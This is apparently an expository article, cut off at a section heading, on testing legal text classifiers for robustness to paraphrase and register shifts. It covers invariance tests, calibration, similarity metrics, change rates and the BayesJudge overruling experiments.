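# Robustness of text classifiers to paraphrase and register shifts in specialised domains

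## Text classifiers, registers and the expectation that a label survives rewording

A text classifier is a program that assigns a passage of text a label from a fixed list. Law firms, hospitals and banks use classifiers to sort more documents than their staff could read. A classifier is robust to paraphrase if its output stays the same when someone rewords a passage without changing the facts. Robustness is a practical concern in specialised fields because people describe the same facts in very different language, as a tenant, a solicitor and a judge would when describing the same eviction.

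Suppose an appeal court decides to abandon one of its own earlier rulings, the invented case *Harlow v. Dean*. It could announce this in a judge's usual words, in plain words, or at length:

- "We now overrule *Harlow v. Dean*."
- "*Harlow v. Dean* is no longer the law, and courts should stop following it."
- "Having considered the arguments of both sides, and mindful of the value of settled law, we conclude that our decision in *Harlow v. Dean* cannot stand, and we therefore overrule it."

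Each version ends *Harlow*'s status as a precedent, a decision that later courts must follow. So it seems that a classifier built to find sentences that overrule earlier cases should give all three the same label. But the plain version lacks the word "overrule", and in the long one the word appears only at the end.

### What goes in and what comes out

A typical classifier first splits the passage into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network turns the tokens into a list of numbers, and a final layer uses that list to compute a score, z_k, for each label k. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of label k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all labels j. The classifier returns the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. With two labels, 1 for "overrules" and 0 for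 "does not", the classifier usually returns 1 when the probability of 1 exceeds 0.5.

A fine-tuned classifier goes through two rounds of training. BERT, a language model from Google, first learned general English from books and Wikipedia, largely by predicting hidden words. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Pretraining Help?*, trained a version called Legal-BERT in the same way on about 3.4 million American court decisions. In the second round, called fine-tuning, they added a final layer for one task and trained the model further on labelled examples of that task. Such a classifier learns the label "overruling" from those examples.

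A prompted model has no training of this kind. It is a general large language model (LLM), such as GPT-4, and the user tells it in words which labels to choose from, sometimes with a few solved examples. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) assembled 162 legal tasks for such models and tested 20 models, partly because most earlier legal benchmarks had assumed fine-tuning. The instruction is part of a prompted model's input, so changing it can also change the answer. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) therefore treats the input as a pair, a text and a prompt, and alters only the text. If both changed, a tester could not tell whether a new answer came from the tenant's wording or the tester's own.

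Confidence is also harder to obtain from a prompted model because it answers in words. An experimenter can look up the probability the model gave to the label word or prompt the model to state its confidence as a number, but the two values may differ.

### Four legal tasks

Much of the legal evidence on rewording comes from four tasks. In one of them, the overruling task, the classifier receives a single sentence from a court opinion and decides whether it is an overruling sentence. Zheng and colleagues define an overruling sentence as one that nullifies an earlier decision as precedent, either through a valid statute or through a decision by the same or a higher court that sets a different rule on the point of law.

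Another task is to flag unfair terms in consumer contracts. Under a European directive of 1993, a term is unfair if the parties did not negotiate it individually and, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. A typical candidate is a clause that lets a company change the agreement at its own discretion. This task is harder for a classifier than overruling. The best Legal-BERT variant of Zheng and colleagues scored an F1 of 0.787 on unfair terms and 0.974 on overruling (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and 1 is perfect).

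In human-rights prediction, the classifier takes an account of the facts of a case before the European Court of Human Rights and predicts whether the court found a violation, or which rights it found were violated. In the remaining task, a model takes a consumer's complaint and chooses a remedy, such as a refund or just an explanation.

The correct label has a different source for each task. Whether a sentence overrules a case depends on what the sentence does. The court has already decided whether there was a violation, and rewording the facts cannot change that decision. A remedy should depend on what happened to the customer. Contract clauses are harder because the annotators judged the wording itself, so a rewritten clause may count as a different clause.

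### Register, style and paraphrase

A register is the kind of language that goes with a situation. Biber and Conrad write in *Register, Genre, and Style* that a description of a register has to cover the situation of use (including people's purposes in it), the words and structures common there, and the reasons why the situation favours them. Conversation has many questions and many uses of "I" and "you" because two people are addressing each other, while news reports have few of these because the reporter addresses nobody in particular. Both contain nouns and pronouns, but in different proportions, and Biber and Conrad stress that very few registers have a word or construction that appears in no other register. A register can be as broad as academic prose or as narrow as the methods sections of medical articles.

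Registers can differ greatly in how often they use a construction, even when the meaning is the same. For example, English speakers can say "I thought that you did it" or drop the "that". *Register as a predictor of linguistic variation* (Biber, 2012) reports counts from 1,000 such clauses in each of three registers. The "that" was kept in 14% of cases in conversation, 73% in newspaper writing and 94% in academic writing. Collocations differ too. "Have" is often followed by "dinner", "fun" or "trouble" in conversation, and by "an effect" or "implications" in informational writing. An editor can therefore move a passage towards another register without using any unusual words.

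Biber and Conrad use "style" for features that reflect the taste of an author or a period and serve no function in the situation. Durant and Leung (2016), in *Language and Law*, mention the recognisable ways of writing of two judges, Lord Denning in Britain and Antonin Scalia in the United States, who both wrote within the register of judicial opinions.

*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) defines a paraphrase as a change of vocabulary and sentence structure that preserves meaning. A paraphrase may stay within a register, as when a judge replaces "we now overrule" with "we hereby overrule", or cross into another, as in the plain version of *Harlow*. A classifier could well handle one kind of paraphrase and fail on the other.

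Legal language is a group of related registers, and Durant and Leung warn against treating statutes, contracts and court opinions as one. Some features recur across these registers, though, and a rewriter can change any of them.

Terms of art are words with a fixed technical meaning. A textbook chapter, *The language of the law*, lists "tort", "alibi" and "bail" as words that all lawyers interpret in the same way. Other terms look like everyday words, which *Developing a contracts law keyword list (CLKL) for academic legal education* identifies as a difficulty for students. For example, "consideration" is what each side gives or promises in return for the other's promise, and a rewriter who replaces it with "careful thought" loses the legal meaning. The textbook chapter also notes fixed collocations such as "it shall be deemed", which a plain version would normally drop.

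Legal sentences are long, and lawyers often interrupt one clause with another, a structure known as centre-embedding. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported in 2022 on a study of contracts by Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson, who give the example of a severance clause that breaks off to define "Total Payments" before it states what happens if tax is due. Their rewrite states the rule first and defines the term in separate sentences. *Even Laypeople Use Legalese* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2024) compared the United States Code with six other genres, from academic texts to film scripts, and found several times as many centre-embedded clauses in the laws. The researchers also asked people without legal training to write either a law against a crime or a story about someone committing it. The laws were more convoluted, so laypeople evidently know the register well enough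 to imitate it.

Legal prose is also impersonal. Tiersma, in *The nature of legal language*, describes it as formal and wordy, with many passives and nominal constructions, which turn an action into a noun, as in "Termination of the tenancy occurred on 1 May". A plain version would say whether the landlord or the tenant ended the tenancy. The original doesn't specify this, so the rewriter has to guess or look it up, and simplifying the sentence can add a fact that the original didn't contain.

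Rewriting text into legalese can introduce its own errors. In *CLASE*, Ma, Ye and Xie (2026) had LLMs turn passages from Chinese judgments into colloquial language and then back again. Some of the restored passages were still too casual. Others were too formal, with archaic and needlessly complex phrasing that often introduced legal concepts the models had made up.

### The invariance condition

The expectation behind the *Harlow* example can now take a formal shape. Write f(x) for the label that a classifier gives to a text x, and r(x) for a rewritten version of x. Then:

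if r(x) keeps every fact relevant to the label, f(r(x)) = f(x).

Software testers call this type of rule a metamorphic relation. It specifies how two outputs should be related when their inputs are related in a certain way. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call a check of this particular rule an invariance test. The tester doesn't need to know the correct label. Both texts share it, so if the classifier gives them different labels, at least one must be wrong. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a sentiment classifier whose answer changes when a synonym replaces a word. Cho and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in GPT-4, which answered "neutral" when asked whether one sentence followed from another, but answered that it did follow after a paraphrase.

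Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because the classifier may mislabel both the original and the reworded text. A program that labels every text 0 always passes. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) therefore also proposes testing with edits that change the correct label, but reports that such edits are hard to produce by any general method.

The condition requires a rewording to preserve "every fact relevant to the label", which is less strict than requiring identical meaning. The long version of *Harlow* adds that the court considered both sides' arguments, but that has no bearing on whether the court overruled the case. Even a small edit, however, can break the condition. Durant and Leung quote the linguist David Crystal's observation that "must", "shall" and "may" separate obligation from discretion in legislation. Changing "the landlord shall return the deposit"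 to "the landlord may return the deposit" takes a right away from the tenant.

Rewording a text, whether by hand or automatically, fairly often changes which label is correct. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) cites a study of several common techniques for altering text, in which a significant portion of the altered examples no longer fit their original label or human raters disagreed about the label. When Cho and colleagues checked 937 apparent violations by hand, only about 60% were real faults of the model. Their tests covered general language tasks and many kinds of edit besides paraphrase, so the figure does not carry over directly to law. Still, it is a good reason to read the rewritten texts before attributing the errors to the classifier.

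### When the wording has legal effect

Martínez and colleagues use the philosopher's term "performative" for legal sentences that change the state of the world they describe, such as "We overrule *Harlow*." The choice of verb can be deliberate. *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025) draws on Dunn's study of how judges overrule, which describes them as caught between a job that requires them to make law and a legitimacy that depends on the fiction that they only interpret it. A judge in that position may well prefer a softer formula such as "We decline to extend *Harlow*," which leaves the old case standing. Rewording this as "we reject *Harlow*" changes what the court did, so a classifier that changes its label in response is correct.

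In some types of legal document, certain provisions must be in capitals to make them conspicuous, according to the MIT report, and the same provision in ordinary type might not meet the requirement. The European directive on unfair terms requires written consumer terms to be in plain, intelligible language, so a rewrite that makes a clause more obscure could affect its legal standing even if the duties stay the same.

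None of these cases refutes the invariance condition, because the wording is itself a relevant fact and the condition does not apply when a rewrite changes it. For contracts, there is some evidence that such cases are not the norm. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported in 2023 that Martínez, Mollica and Gibson had asked more than 100 lawyers to rate contracts in legalese and in plain English. The lawyers judged the plain versions equally enforceable and of higher quality. A specialist in contract drafting disputes the study in Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, calling its design flawed and the resulting article misleading. Lawyers' ratings are also not court rulings. It seems reasonable to presume that a careful plain version of a contract term has the same effect, and to have a lawyer check this wherever a test depends on it.

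### Confidence, calibration and the Brier score

The invariance condition compares labels only. A classifier also reports a confidence, and rewording can move that a long way before the label gives.

The Brier score measures how close a classifier's probabilities are to the true labels. For a task with two labels, let p be the probability that the classifier gives to label 1, and let y be the true label, 1 or 0. The squared error for one text is (p − y)², and the Brier score is the average of this over all texts. A lower score is better, and a classifier that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25.

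If a sentence overrules a case (y = 1) and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.95, the squared error is (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025. Suppose the probability falls to 0.55 after rewording. It is still above 0.5, so a count of changed labels would miss the drop. But the squared error is now (0.55 − 1)² = 0.2025, which is 81 times as large and close to the 0.25 that a prediction of 0.5 would give. A further fall to 0.45 would change the label but add only 0.10 to the error, bringing it to 0.3025, so more information was lost while the label was still correct.

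A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the labels it gives at 80% confidence are right. This is a property of groups of predictions, so the single sentence above cannot show good or bad calibration. Suppose a classifier labels a hundred reworded sentences, each with a confidence of 0.55. If about 55 of the labels are right, it is calibrated on these texts, and if all hundred are right, it is underconfident. Good calibration does not guarantee a good Brier score. A calibrated classifier that always gives a confidence of 0.95 will average 0.0475, mostly because the 5% of cases it gets wrong score 0.9025 each. A calibrated classifier that always gives 0.55 will average 0.2475.

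Requiring the probability as well as the label to stay the same after rewording would often be too strict, since a plain version may be slightly more ambiguous than the original and so warrant lower confidence. But large drops affect how sentences are handled in practice. If a firm automatically accepts labels with a probability above 0.8 and sends the rest to a lawyer, it will accept the label for the original sentence in the example but send the paraphrase for review.

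## How a rewording test is built and how changed labels are counted

In a rewording test, the tester chooses texts, rewrites them, checks that the meaning hasn't changed, runs the classifier on both versions and compares the labels. For *Harlow v. Dean*, the tester would write the plain version, have a lawyer confirm that it still means the case is overruled, and see whether the classifier labels both sentences "overruling". Checking the meaning is the hardest step, and a changed label counts against the classifier only if the rewrite passes that check.

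### Choosing texts and rewriting them

Testers usually draw texts from the part of a dataset that the classifier did not see in training. This is hard to guarantee when an LLM is prompted to classify court decisions, because LLMs are trained on much of the public internet. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, turned 500 decisions of US federal appeals courts into short legal questions. They changed the names of the people and companies because the originals were almost certainly in the models' training data. A model that has memorised a case might give the same answer to both wordings and so appear more robust than it is.

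The choice of texts also limits what the result covers. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) used only passages from Quebec insurance forms that were one to five sentences long and that a readability formula rated as difficult. These passages leave plenty of room for simplification, but the results may not hold for the easier sentences in the same forms.

A person can write the second version of a clause by hand, as Martínez and colleagues did with contracts, and keep track of which words have legal effect. But this is slow, and ready-made pairs are scarce. Beauchemin and colleagues found only three French collections that pair complex text with simpler text, and none contained legal text.

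A paraphrase model, which is a language model trained on pairs of sentences with similar meanings, is a faster way to produce rewordings. In *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023) used one to produce 14,400 sentences. They discarded those that shared too many words with the original, which left 2,449. Crowdworkers accepted 1,350 of these as grammatical and similar in meaning, so less than a tenth of the output was usable for the test. A general paraphrase model like this also takes no instructions about register.

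A tester can instruct an LLM to rewrite a text in casual English, formal English or, as in the experiments on court sentences in the next section, as "advanced" or "extended" legal text. The prompt is easy to write, but the LLM may alter the vocabulary, sentence length and order of information all at once. If the classifier's label then changes, the tester can't tell which alteration caused it.

Fixed word lists restrict the rewriter far more. In *Small Learned Projections for Semantic-Reversal-Aware Retrieval with Spectral Acceleration*, Karim (2026) used a list to keep the legally decisive words identical and could reword only 194 of 299 legal cases. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) applies the same idea to tax law through an LLM prompt that allows a few one-word synonyms and forbids any change to terms of art. The model must leave a word unchanged unless it is certain that the word is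 not a term of art.

These restrictions preserve the meaning but largely prevent a shift of register. A plain version of *Harlow* has to replace "overrule", so a word list that protects "overrule" can't produce one. Word lists are therefore better for testing paraphrase within legal language than for testing plain versions of it.

### Controlled changes and human checks

In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) altered one feature of language at a time, which made it easier to trace the cause of a changed label. They wrote instructions for 17 kinds of change, including misspellings, passive voice, negation, casual style and Singlish (Singaporean creole English). GPT-4o applied each kind to about 100 texts per task. The researchers then measured the edit distance, the number of characters one has to add, delete or replace to turn the original into the rewrite, and discarded rewrites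 that had changed more than expected.

For the classification tasks, four annotators judged each remaining text in two stages. They first checked whether it was fluent and contained the intended change. For most kinds of change, 70–90% of texts passed. The annotators then labelled the text without knowing the original's label. The researchers rejected texts that the annotators found too ambiguous to label.

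Blind relabelling is the most useful part of this procedure for legal work, because the invariance condition depends on the correct label staying the same, and similarity of meaning does not guarantee that. Verma and colleagues checked 1,178 pairs that crowdworkers had approved as similar in meaning and found 52 in which the original label might no longer fit. For court sentences, the relabellers would need legal training.

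*FLUKE* covers six tasks, none of them legal. In one, a model has to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Switching from active to passive voice changed whether the answer was right in 26% of texts, averaged over eight models. Switching to a casual style did so in 16%, and adding spelling mistakes in less than 6%. But when the task was finding names in a text, changing capital letters had more effect than changing style. A tester can't assume that a classifier that handles typing errors well will also handle a new register, or that results from one task will apply to another.

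*Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) offers a similar framework called AUGMENT, with five kinds of paraphrase: different prepositions, synonyms, a change of grammatical voice, formal style and African American English. Each rewrite has to follow the instruction, keep the meaning and read like something a real user would write. Human annotators accepted 92% of ChatGPT's formal rewrites and 89% of DeepSeek's. For synonyms, they accepted 84% of ChatGPT's rewrites and 71% of DeepSeek's.

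The annotators also recorded the main fault of each rejected rewrite. From their figures, about 7% of ChatGPT's synonym rewrites failed because the meaning had changed, compared with 1% of its formal rewrites. For DeepSeek, the figures were 13% and 4%. So a small edit is not necessarily safer than a change of register. These rewrites were of short everyday scenarios, and synonyms are probably riskier in legal text. Beauchemin and colleagues give the example of "automobile" and "vehicle", which many people use interchangeably, although in Quebec law a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile.

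Checking rewrites by hand takes time, so testers with thousands of them look for automatic checks. LLMs can audit the rewrites, but their results may differ. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) used two LLMs to audit reworded consumer complaints. One flagged material changes of fact in 3.3% of the complaints, and the other in 11.7%.

### Why similarity scores cannot certify legal meaning

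Many automatic checks measure how similar two texts are. A language model turns each text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and the check computes the cosine similarity of the two lists. This is highest when they point in the same direction. BERTScore, a widely used metric, compares the embeddings of individual tokens and combines the results. Words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so rewording lowers these scores less than it lowers a count of shared words. But Chataigner and colleagues found that BERTScore was high for nearly all rewrites, valid or not, so it gave little indication of whether the meaning had shifted.

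Beauchemin and colleagues tried to build a better metric for legal meaning preservation, which they define as how well a text "conveys the legal details and exceptions and does not misrepresent the law". GPT-4 Turbo simplified 297 passages from the insurance forms, and five law students rated each result from 1 to 10. Each student first decided whether the simplification was accurate, imprecise or off-track, which set a maximum score, and then deducted a point for each error, such as an omission or an invented fact. Any two students gave the same score only 26% of the time, and two of the five were much stricter than the rest.

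The researchers then fine-tuned a French BERT-type model, JUDGEBERT, to predict the average rating. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.74, where 1 would be perfect. BERTScore reached 0.46, and six other metrics ranged from −0.05 to 0.38, though most of these were designed for English and may have performed worse on French as a result.

Two sanity checks also tested whether JUDGEBERT gave a score of at least 99% to two identical sentences and at most 1% to two unrelated ones. JUDGEBERT failed both checks on every pair when trained on the ratings alone, but passed both on every pair after the researchers added 594 training examples modelled on the checks.

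In *LexFlip*, Baral (2026) argues that even a perfect result on these checks proves little. A metric that only measured shared words could pass, because identical clauses share all their words and unrelated clauses share few. A clause with nearly the same words but a different legal effect is a more revealing case. Baral created 373 of these by making single edits to French sentences from two Quebec statutes. Some edits replaced *doit* ("must") with *peut* ("may") or dropped a negation. Others swapped the insurer and the insured, multiplied an amount by ten or changed "before" to "after". On average, the edited clauses kept 93% of the tokens.

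Let m(a, b) be the score that a metric gives to two texts. For an original clause s, its edited version s′ and an unrelated clause u, Baral defines the margin as

(m(s, s) − m(s, s′)) / (m(s, s) − m(s, u)).

A margin of 0 means the edit did not change the score, and a margin of 1 means the edit lowered it as much as substituting an unrelated clause would. One version of BERTScore averaged 1.000 for identical clauses, 0.982 for edited ones and 0.193 for unrelated ones. Its margin is therefore (1.000 − 0.982) / (1.000 − 0.193), or about 0.02.

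| Scoring method in Baral's test | Identical clause | Edited clause | Unrelated clause | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |
| LLM judge (DeepSeek) | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
| Shared words | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| Sentence embeddings (LaBSE) | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 |
| BERTScore (CamemBERTv2) | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |

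All seven embedding and BERTScore metrics had margins below 0.04, smaller than the margin for a simple measure of shared words. They always ranked the identical clause above the edited one, but the gap was so small that a harmless synonym might well produce the same drop. A tester who accepted every rewrite with a BERTScore above 0.95 would accept most of these reversals.

The same weakness appears in search. Karim took statements from law, medicine, patents and finance and made near-copies that meant something different, such as one giving a dose of 5,000 mg instead of 500 mg. With one common embedding model and a pool of 5,000 texts, the altered copy was in the top ten results for 82–100% of queries.

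Agreement with human ratings does not rule out this fault. Baral reanalysed the law students' ratings and found that they had a correlation of 0.64 with the difference in length between the original and the simplification, higher than with any embedding or entailment metric. This is probably because the most common error was omission, which shortens a text. But length is almost useless for detecting the *LexFlip* edits, with a margin of 0.011. JUDGEBERT was not among the 13 scoring methods in that test, so it is unknown whether it would detect "may" in place of "must".

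### Checking entailment in both directions

Natural language inference (NLI) models return a probability that one text entails another, meaning that a reader who accepts the first would infer the second. Two texts with the same meaning should entail each other, so the tester runs the model in both directions and keeps the lower probability. A rewrite that the original does not entail has probably added something, and one that does not entail the original has probably left something out.

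Checking entailment in only one direction can miss a serious error. "The landlord shall return the deposit" arguably entails "the landlord may return the deposit", since a duty to do something normally implies permission to do it. But permission does not entail a duty, so only checking whether the rewrite entails the original reveals that the tenant has lost a right. In Baral's test, the margins were 0.42 and 0.47 for the separate directions, and 0.67 when the lower score was used for each pair.

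An NLI model checks rewrites much better than a similarity score does, but it still can't confirm that a rewrite keeps the original meaning. Identical clauses scored only 0.78 on average, and in about 7% of items the edited clause scored at least as high as the identical one. Baral also warns that NLI training data contains many negations and opposites, so the model may have done well partly because it was trained on similar edits.

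*LexFlip* also has no harmless paraphrases for comparison. If entailment scores fall for accurate plain-language versions too, a strict filter would discard the most heavily reworded versions and make the test easier than it should be.

The LLM judge in the table followed the law students' marking scheme and gave the edited clauses an average of 6.7 out of 10, apparently because each contained just one error. When Baral removed the list of error types from the prompt, the margin rose from 0.42 to 0.69. The judge also scored inconsistently by direction, giving 4.7 when "may" replaced "must" but 8.0 when "must" replaced "may", although both edits change the law. Baral recommends using such scores to decide which clauses a person should review first, which also seems the right use for them in a rewording test.

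### Counting changed labels

The classifier then labels both versions under the same settings and, for a prompted model, with the same prompt. The change rate is the share of texts for which the two labels differ:

change rate = (number of texts with f(r(x)) ≠ f(x)) / (total number of texts).

The share of labels that change after rewriting does not depend on whether either label is correct, so it can be much larger than the change in accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 200 sentences as overruling or not, and gets 160 right. After rewriting, 12 of those 160 labels become wrong, and 10 of the 40 wrong labels become right. Accuracy falls from 80% to 79%, with 158 labels now correct, but 22 labels, or 11%, have changed.

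The two measures differ because gains and losses cancel out in accuracy but both count towards the change rate. Here the change in accuracy is (10 − 12)/200 = −1%, while the change rate is (10 + 12)/200 = 11%. A firm that looked only at accuracy would see almost no effect, even though rewording changed the label of about one sentence in nine. If the task has three or more labels, a text can also move from one wrong label to another, which raises the change rate without affecting accuracy.

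In 2023, Verma and colleagues tested how five models, ranging from one that averages word embeddings to GPT-3, decided whether one sentence followed from another. Their test set, PaRTE, contains 1,126 examples of this entailment task in original and paraphrased form.

| Model in PaRTE | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, paraphrased | Change rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word embeddings | 54.0% | 54.7% | 15.3% |
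| BiLSTM (an older neural network) | 51.6% | 51.2% | 16.7% |
| BERT | 72.1% | 72.6% | 9.5% |
| RoBERTa | 83.8% | 82.6% | 8.0% |
| GPT-3 | 80.9% | 79.1% | 10.1% |

BERT's accuracy rose slightly, although the percentages imply that 107 of its answers changed, 56 from wrong to right and 51 from right to wrong. The models are old and the sentences came from general sources, so the change rates are weak evidence about current legal classifiers, but the arithmetic applies to any classifier.

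Models also changed their answers more often when their original answer was wrong. RoBERTa changed 5.5% of its correct answers and 20.9% of its incorrect ones. A classifier with many errors may therefore have a high change rate partly because it was guessing, so it helps to report the rates for correct and incorrect answers separately.

Otmakhova and colleagues use a slightly different measure, which for most of their tasks is the share of texts where a right answer becomes wrong or a wrong one becomes right. This also works for edits that change the correct label, since a robust classifier then has to change its answer to stay right. However, it does not count changes from one wrong label to another, so it is not interchangeable with the change rate for tasks with more than two labels.

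The change rate misses drops in confidence that leave the label the same, so Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, recommend comparing the full probabilities where these are available. A low change rate can also result from one-sided data. In one of the paper's medical tasks, a model gave the same answer for 99 of 100 patients, which left little room to observe any effect.

If 22 of 200 texts change label, the 95% confidence interval for the change rate runs from roughly 7% to 16%. A tester would need many more texts to show that one register changes labels slightly more often than another.

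### Separating the effect of register from other causes

When 11% of labels change, some of them might have changed without any rewriting, so the tester should also score the same text more than once before concluding that the register caused the changes.

A fine-tuned classifier normally returns the same probabilities each time it is given the same text. Prompted models can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from their answers. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested three models from 2024 at this setting, asking each of their 500 questions 20 times. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. The researchers suggest that small differences in rounding between servers or in the order of calculations may be the cause, but the companies do not disclose enough to confirm this.

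These figures count a question if even one of its 20 answers differed, whereas a rewording test usually compares just two answers, so they are not change rates. If a model gives one answer 19 times out of 20, two random runs will disagree with a probability of 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%. The questions were also unusually hard, since each came from a case on which the judges had disagreed. Simple tasks such as overruling should produce less variation, but a tester can easily measure this rather than assume it.

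The tester needs a paraphrase in the *same* register to measure how the classifier responds to rewording in general, because repeated scoring does not show this. If plain versions of court sentences change 11% of labels and reworded judicial versions change 10%, switching to the plain register adds very little.

When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. It changed 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone. The difference was not statistically significant, so the changes after the gender swap may reflect sensitivity to rewording rather than gender bias.

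The two rewrites should also alter a similar amount of text. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer about whether a patient could manage at home in 6% of cases when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when it altered 60%. Comparing a long formal version with a light paraphrase could therefore make register look more important than it is. To avoid this, the researchers had an LLM match the share of tokens changed in each paraphrase to the share changed in the original edit.

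When Yang and colleagues used this control to reanalyse an earlier study of how patients' gender and style affected medical advice, only 5 of 120 comparisons remained significant. Repeated scoring was a much less demanding control. The effect of the edit exceeded the model's random variation in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, task and model, but it exceeded the effect of paraphrasing in only 2 of those 14.

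This null result doesn't rule out an effect of register. The sample had only 100 patients, and if some paraphrases accidentally changed the meaning, they made the standard of comparison too high. The result also doesn't show that the model is robust, because a classifier that changes 14% of its labels after any paraphrase is unreliable whether or not register has an effect of its own.

### Edits that should change the label

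The remaining comparison is a positive control, an edit that changes a relevant fact and should therefore change the answer. It detects a program that gives every text the same label. In a very simple version, Yang and colleagues swapped the gender terms in a patient's description and asked whether the patient was male. The two Llama models they tested changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases. The negative control, adding a year to the patient's age, had almost no effect on the answer to the same question.

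To build positive controls for legal text, the tester must decide which facts matter. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) separates paraphrases, reordered facts and irrelevant narration, which should not change a judgment, from changes to legal conditions such as self-defence, attempt or a defendant's surrender. For the overruling task, the tester could change "We overrule *Harlow*" to "We decline to overrule *Harlow*". A classifier that relies only on the word "overrule" will probably fail, because the word appears in both versions.

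*Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of sensitivity by using Gemini 2.0 Flash to plant flaws in commercial contracts, producing more than 7,500 altered documents. There are five types of flaw (ambiguity, omission, inconsistency, misused terms and faulty structure). Each type has one version that conflicts with the law and another that contradicts a different part of the contract, which makes ten categories. In the simplest task, a model had to say whether a contract, original or altered, contained any discrepancy.

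Llama 3.3 70B detected only 15–26% of the altered contracts from one of the two source collections, depending on the category, and GPT-4o-mini detected 47–62% of those from the other. Both models are now old, and the benchmark's quality rests partly on the judgement of non-lawyers. Three language-technology researchers approved almost 99% of the planted flaws in a sample, and a single legal expert confirmed that the categories were realistic. The failures still show why stable labels are not enough, because a model that overlooks a missing liability clause will usually give the same answer when someone rewords the rest of the contract.

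Gemini 2.5 Flash could barely tell altered contracts from originals in the collection that GPT-4o-mini had struggled with. It detected about 92% of the contracts with a planted legal ambiguity, but only 49% of the contracts it flagged were altered, and its overall accuracy was 48%. These figures imply that it also flagged about 95% of the original contracts. A model that flags nearly every contract would have a very low change rate in a rewording test and a high detection rate on altered contracts, so only its answers on unaltered contracts would expose the problem.

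## Court sentences made plainer or more legal: the overruling experiments

*BayesJudge* (Azam, Razzak and colleagues, 2024) reports an early rewording test on legal text, using the overruling task. When the researchers paraphrased court sentences into simpler English, their classifiers missed many of the sentences that overrule a case. In a separate experiment, they had ChatGPT make some sentences sound more legal, and the classifier's accuracy rose. Together, the results suggest that these classifiers work better the more legal the language is. The evidence that simpler wording hurts performance is fairly good. The gain from more legal wording is harder to interpret, because the researchers rewrote only the sentences for which the classifier's predictions were least certain.

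### The Overruling dataset

The dataset contains 2,400 sentences from Casetext, a legal research company. Attorneys picked out the overruling sentences by hand, and Casetext drew the others at random from its collection of case law. The random sentences are unlikely to include many overruling ones because, as Zheng and colleagues explain, fewer than 1% of cases overrule another case, and those that do usually contain only one sentence with overruling language.

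The task is easy partly because difficult non-overruling sentences, such as "We decline to overrule *Harlow*", will be rare in a random sample. In one of the published non-overruling examples, police find a syringe in a purse, which a classifier can reject without using any information about precedent. The overruling sentences are easy to spot too, since judges often use explicit words such as "overrule" and "disapprove" that even simple rules can usually detect. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a small neural network with no legal pretraining reached an F1 of 0.910, and ordinary BERT reached 0.958. A high score on the original sentences therefore doesn't show that a classifier would recognise an overruling worded differently.

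### Four models and a method for estimating uncertainty

Azam and colleagues fine-tuned four small models of roughly BERT's size (110 million parameters):

- BERT, which learned from general English.
- Legal-BERT, which learned from 12 gigabytes of English legal text, including legislation and contracts.
- Custom Legal-BERT, which is Zheng and colleagues' own model and learned from 37 gigabytes of American court decisions. The plain name "Legal-BERT" refers to a different model in these experiments.
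- Legal-RoBERTa, which learned from a collection of legal text called LeXFiles.

They wanted probabilities that reflect how uncertain a model is, and used a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step of training, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Programmers normally turn dropout off once training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, so the same sentence gets a slightly different probability each time it goes through the network. The classifier makes T passes and averages the results:

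p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T.

If four passes give 0.97, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.94, the average is 0.96 and the passes agree. If they give 0.9, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2, the average is 0.525, and the spread shows that the answer depends on which units happened to be off.

BayesJudge adds a kernel and a prior to this. The kernel transforms the list of numbers that represents a sentence. Azam and colleagues chose a squared kernel, which in its usual form compares two lists x and y by computing (x · y)². This uses products of pairs of numbers in each list, so the classifier can combine features. The other kernels they tried scored about 5% lower.

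The prior is a Beta distribution over the probability of switching off a unit. The researchers describe its two parameters as the numbers of successes and failures in an imaginary earlier experiment, and they set both to 0.0001. On that reading, the prior is equivalent to 0.0002 observations, so it can hardly supply much knowledge about law, although the researchers present doing so as one of the prior's purposes.

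The baseline models also use Monte Carlo dropout, following an earlier method for detecting hate speech, but they lack the kernel and the prior. Comparing a baseline model with its BayesJudge version therefore tests those two additions, not dropout.

### Paraphrasing the test sentences

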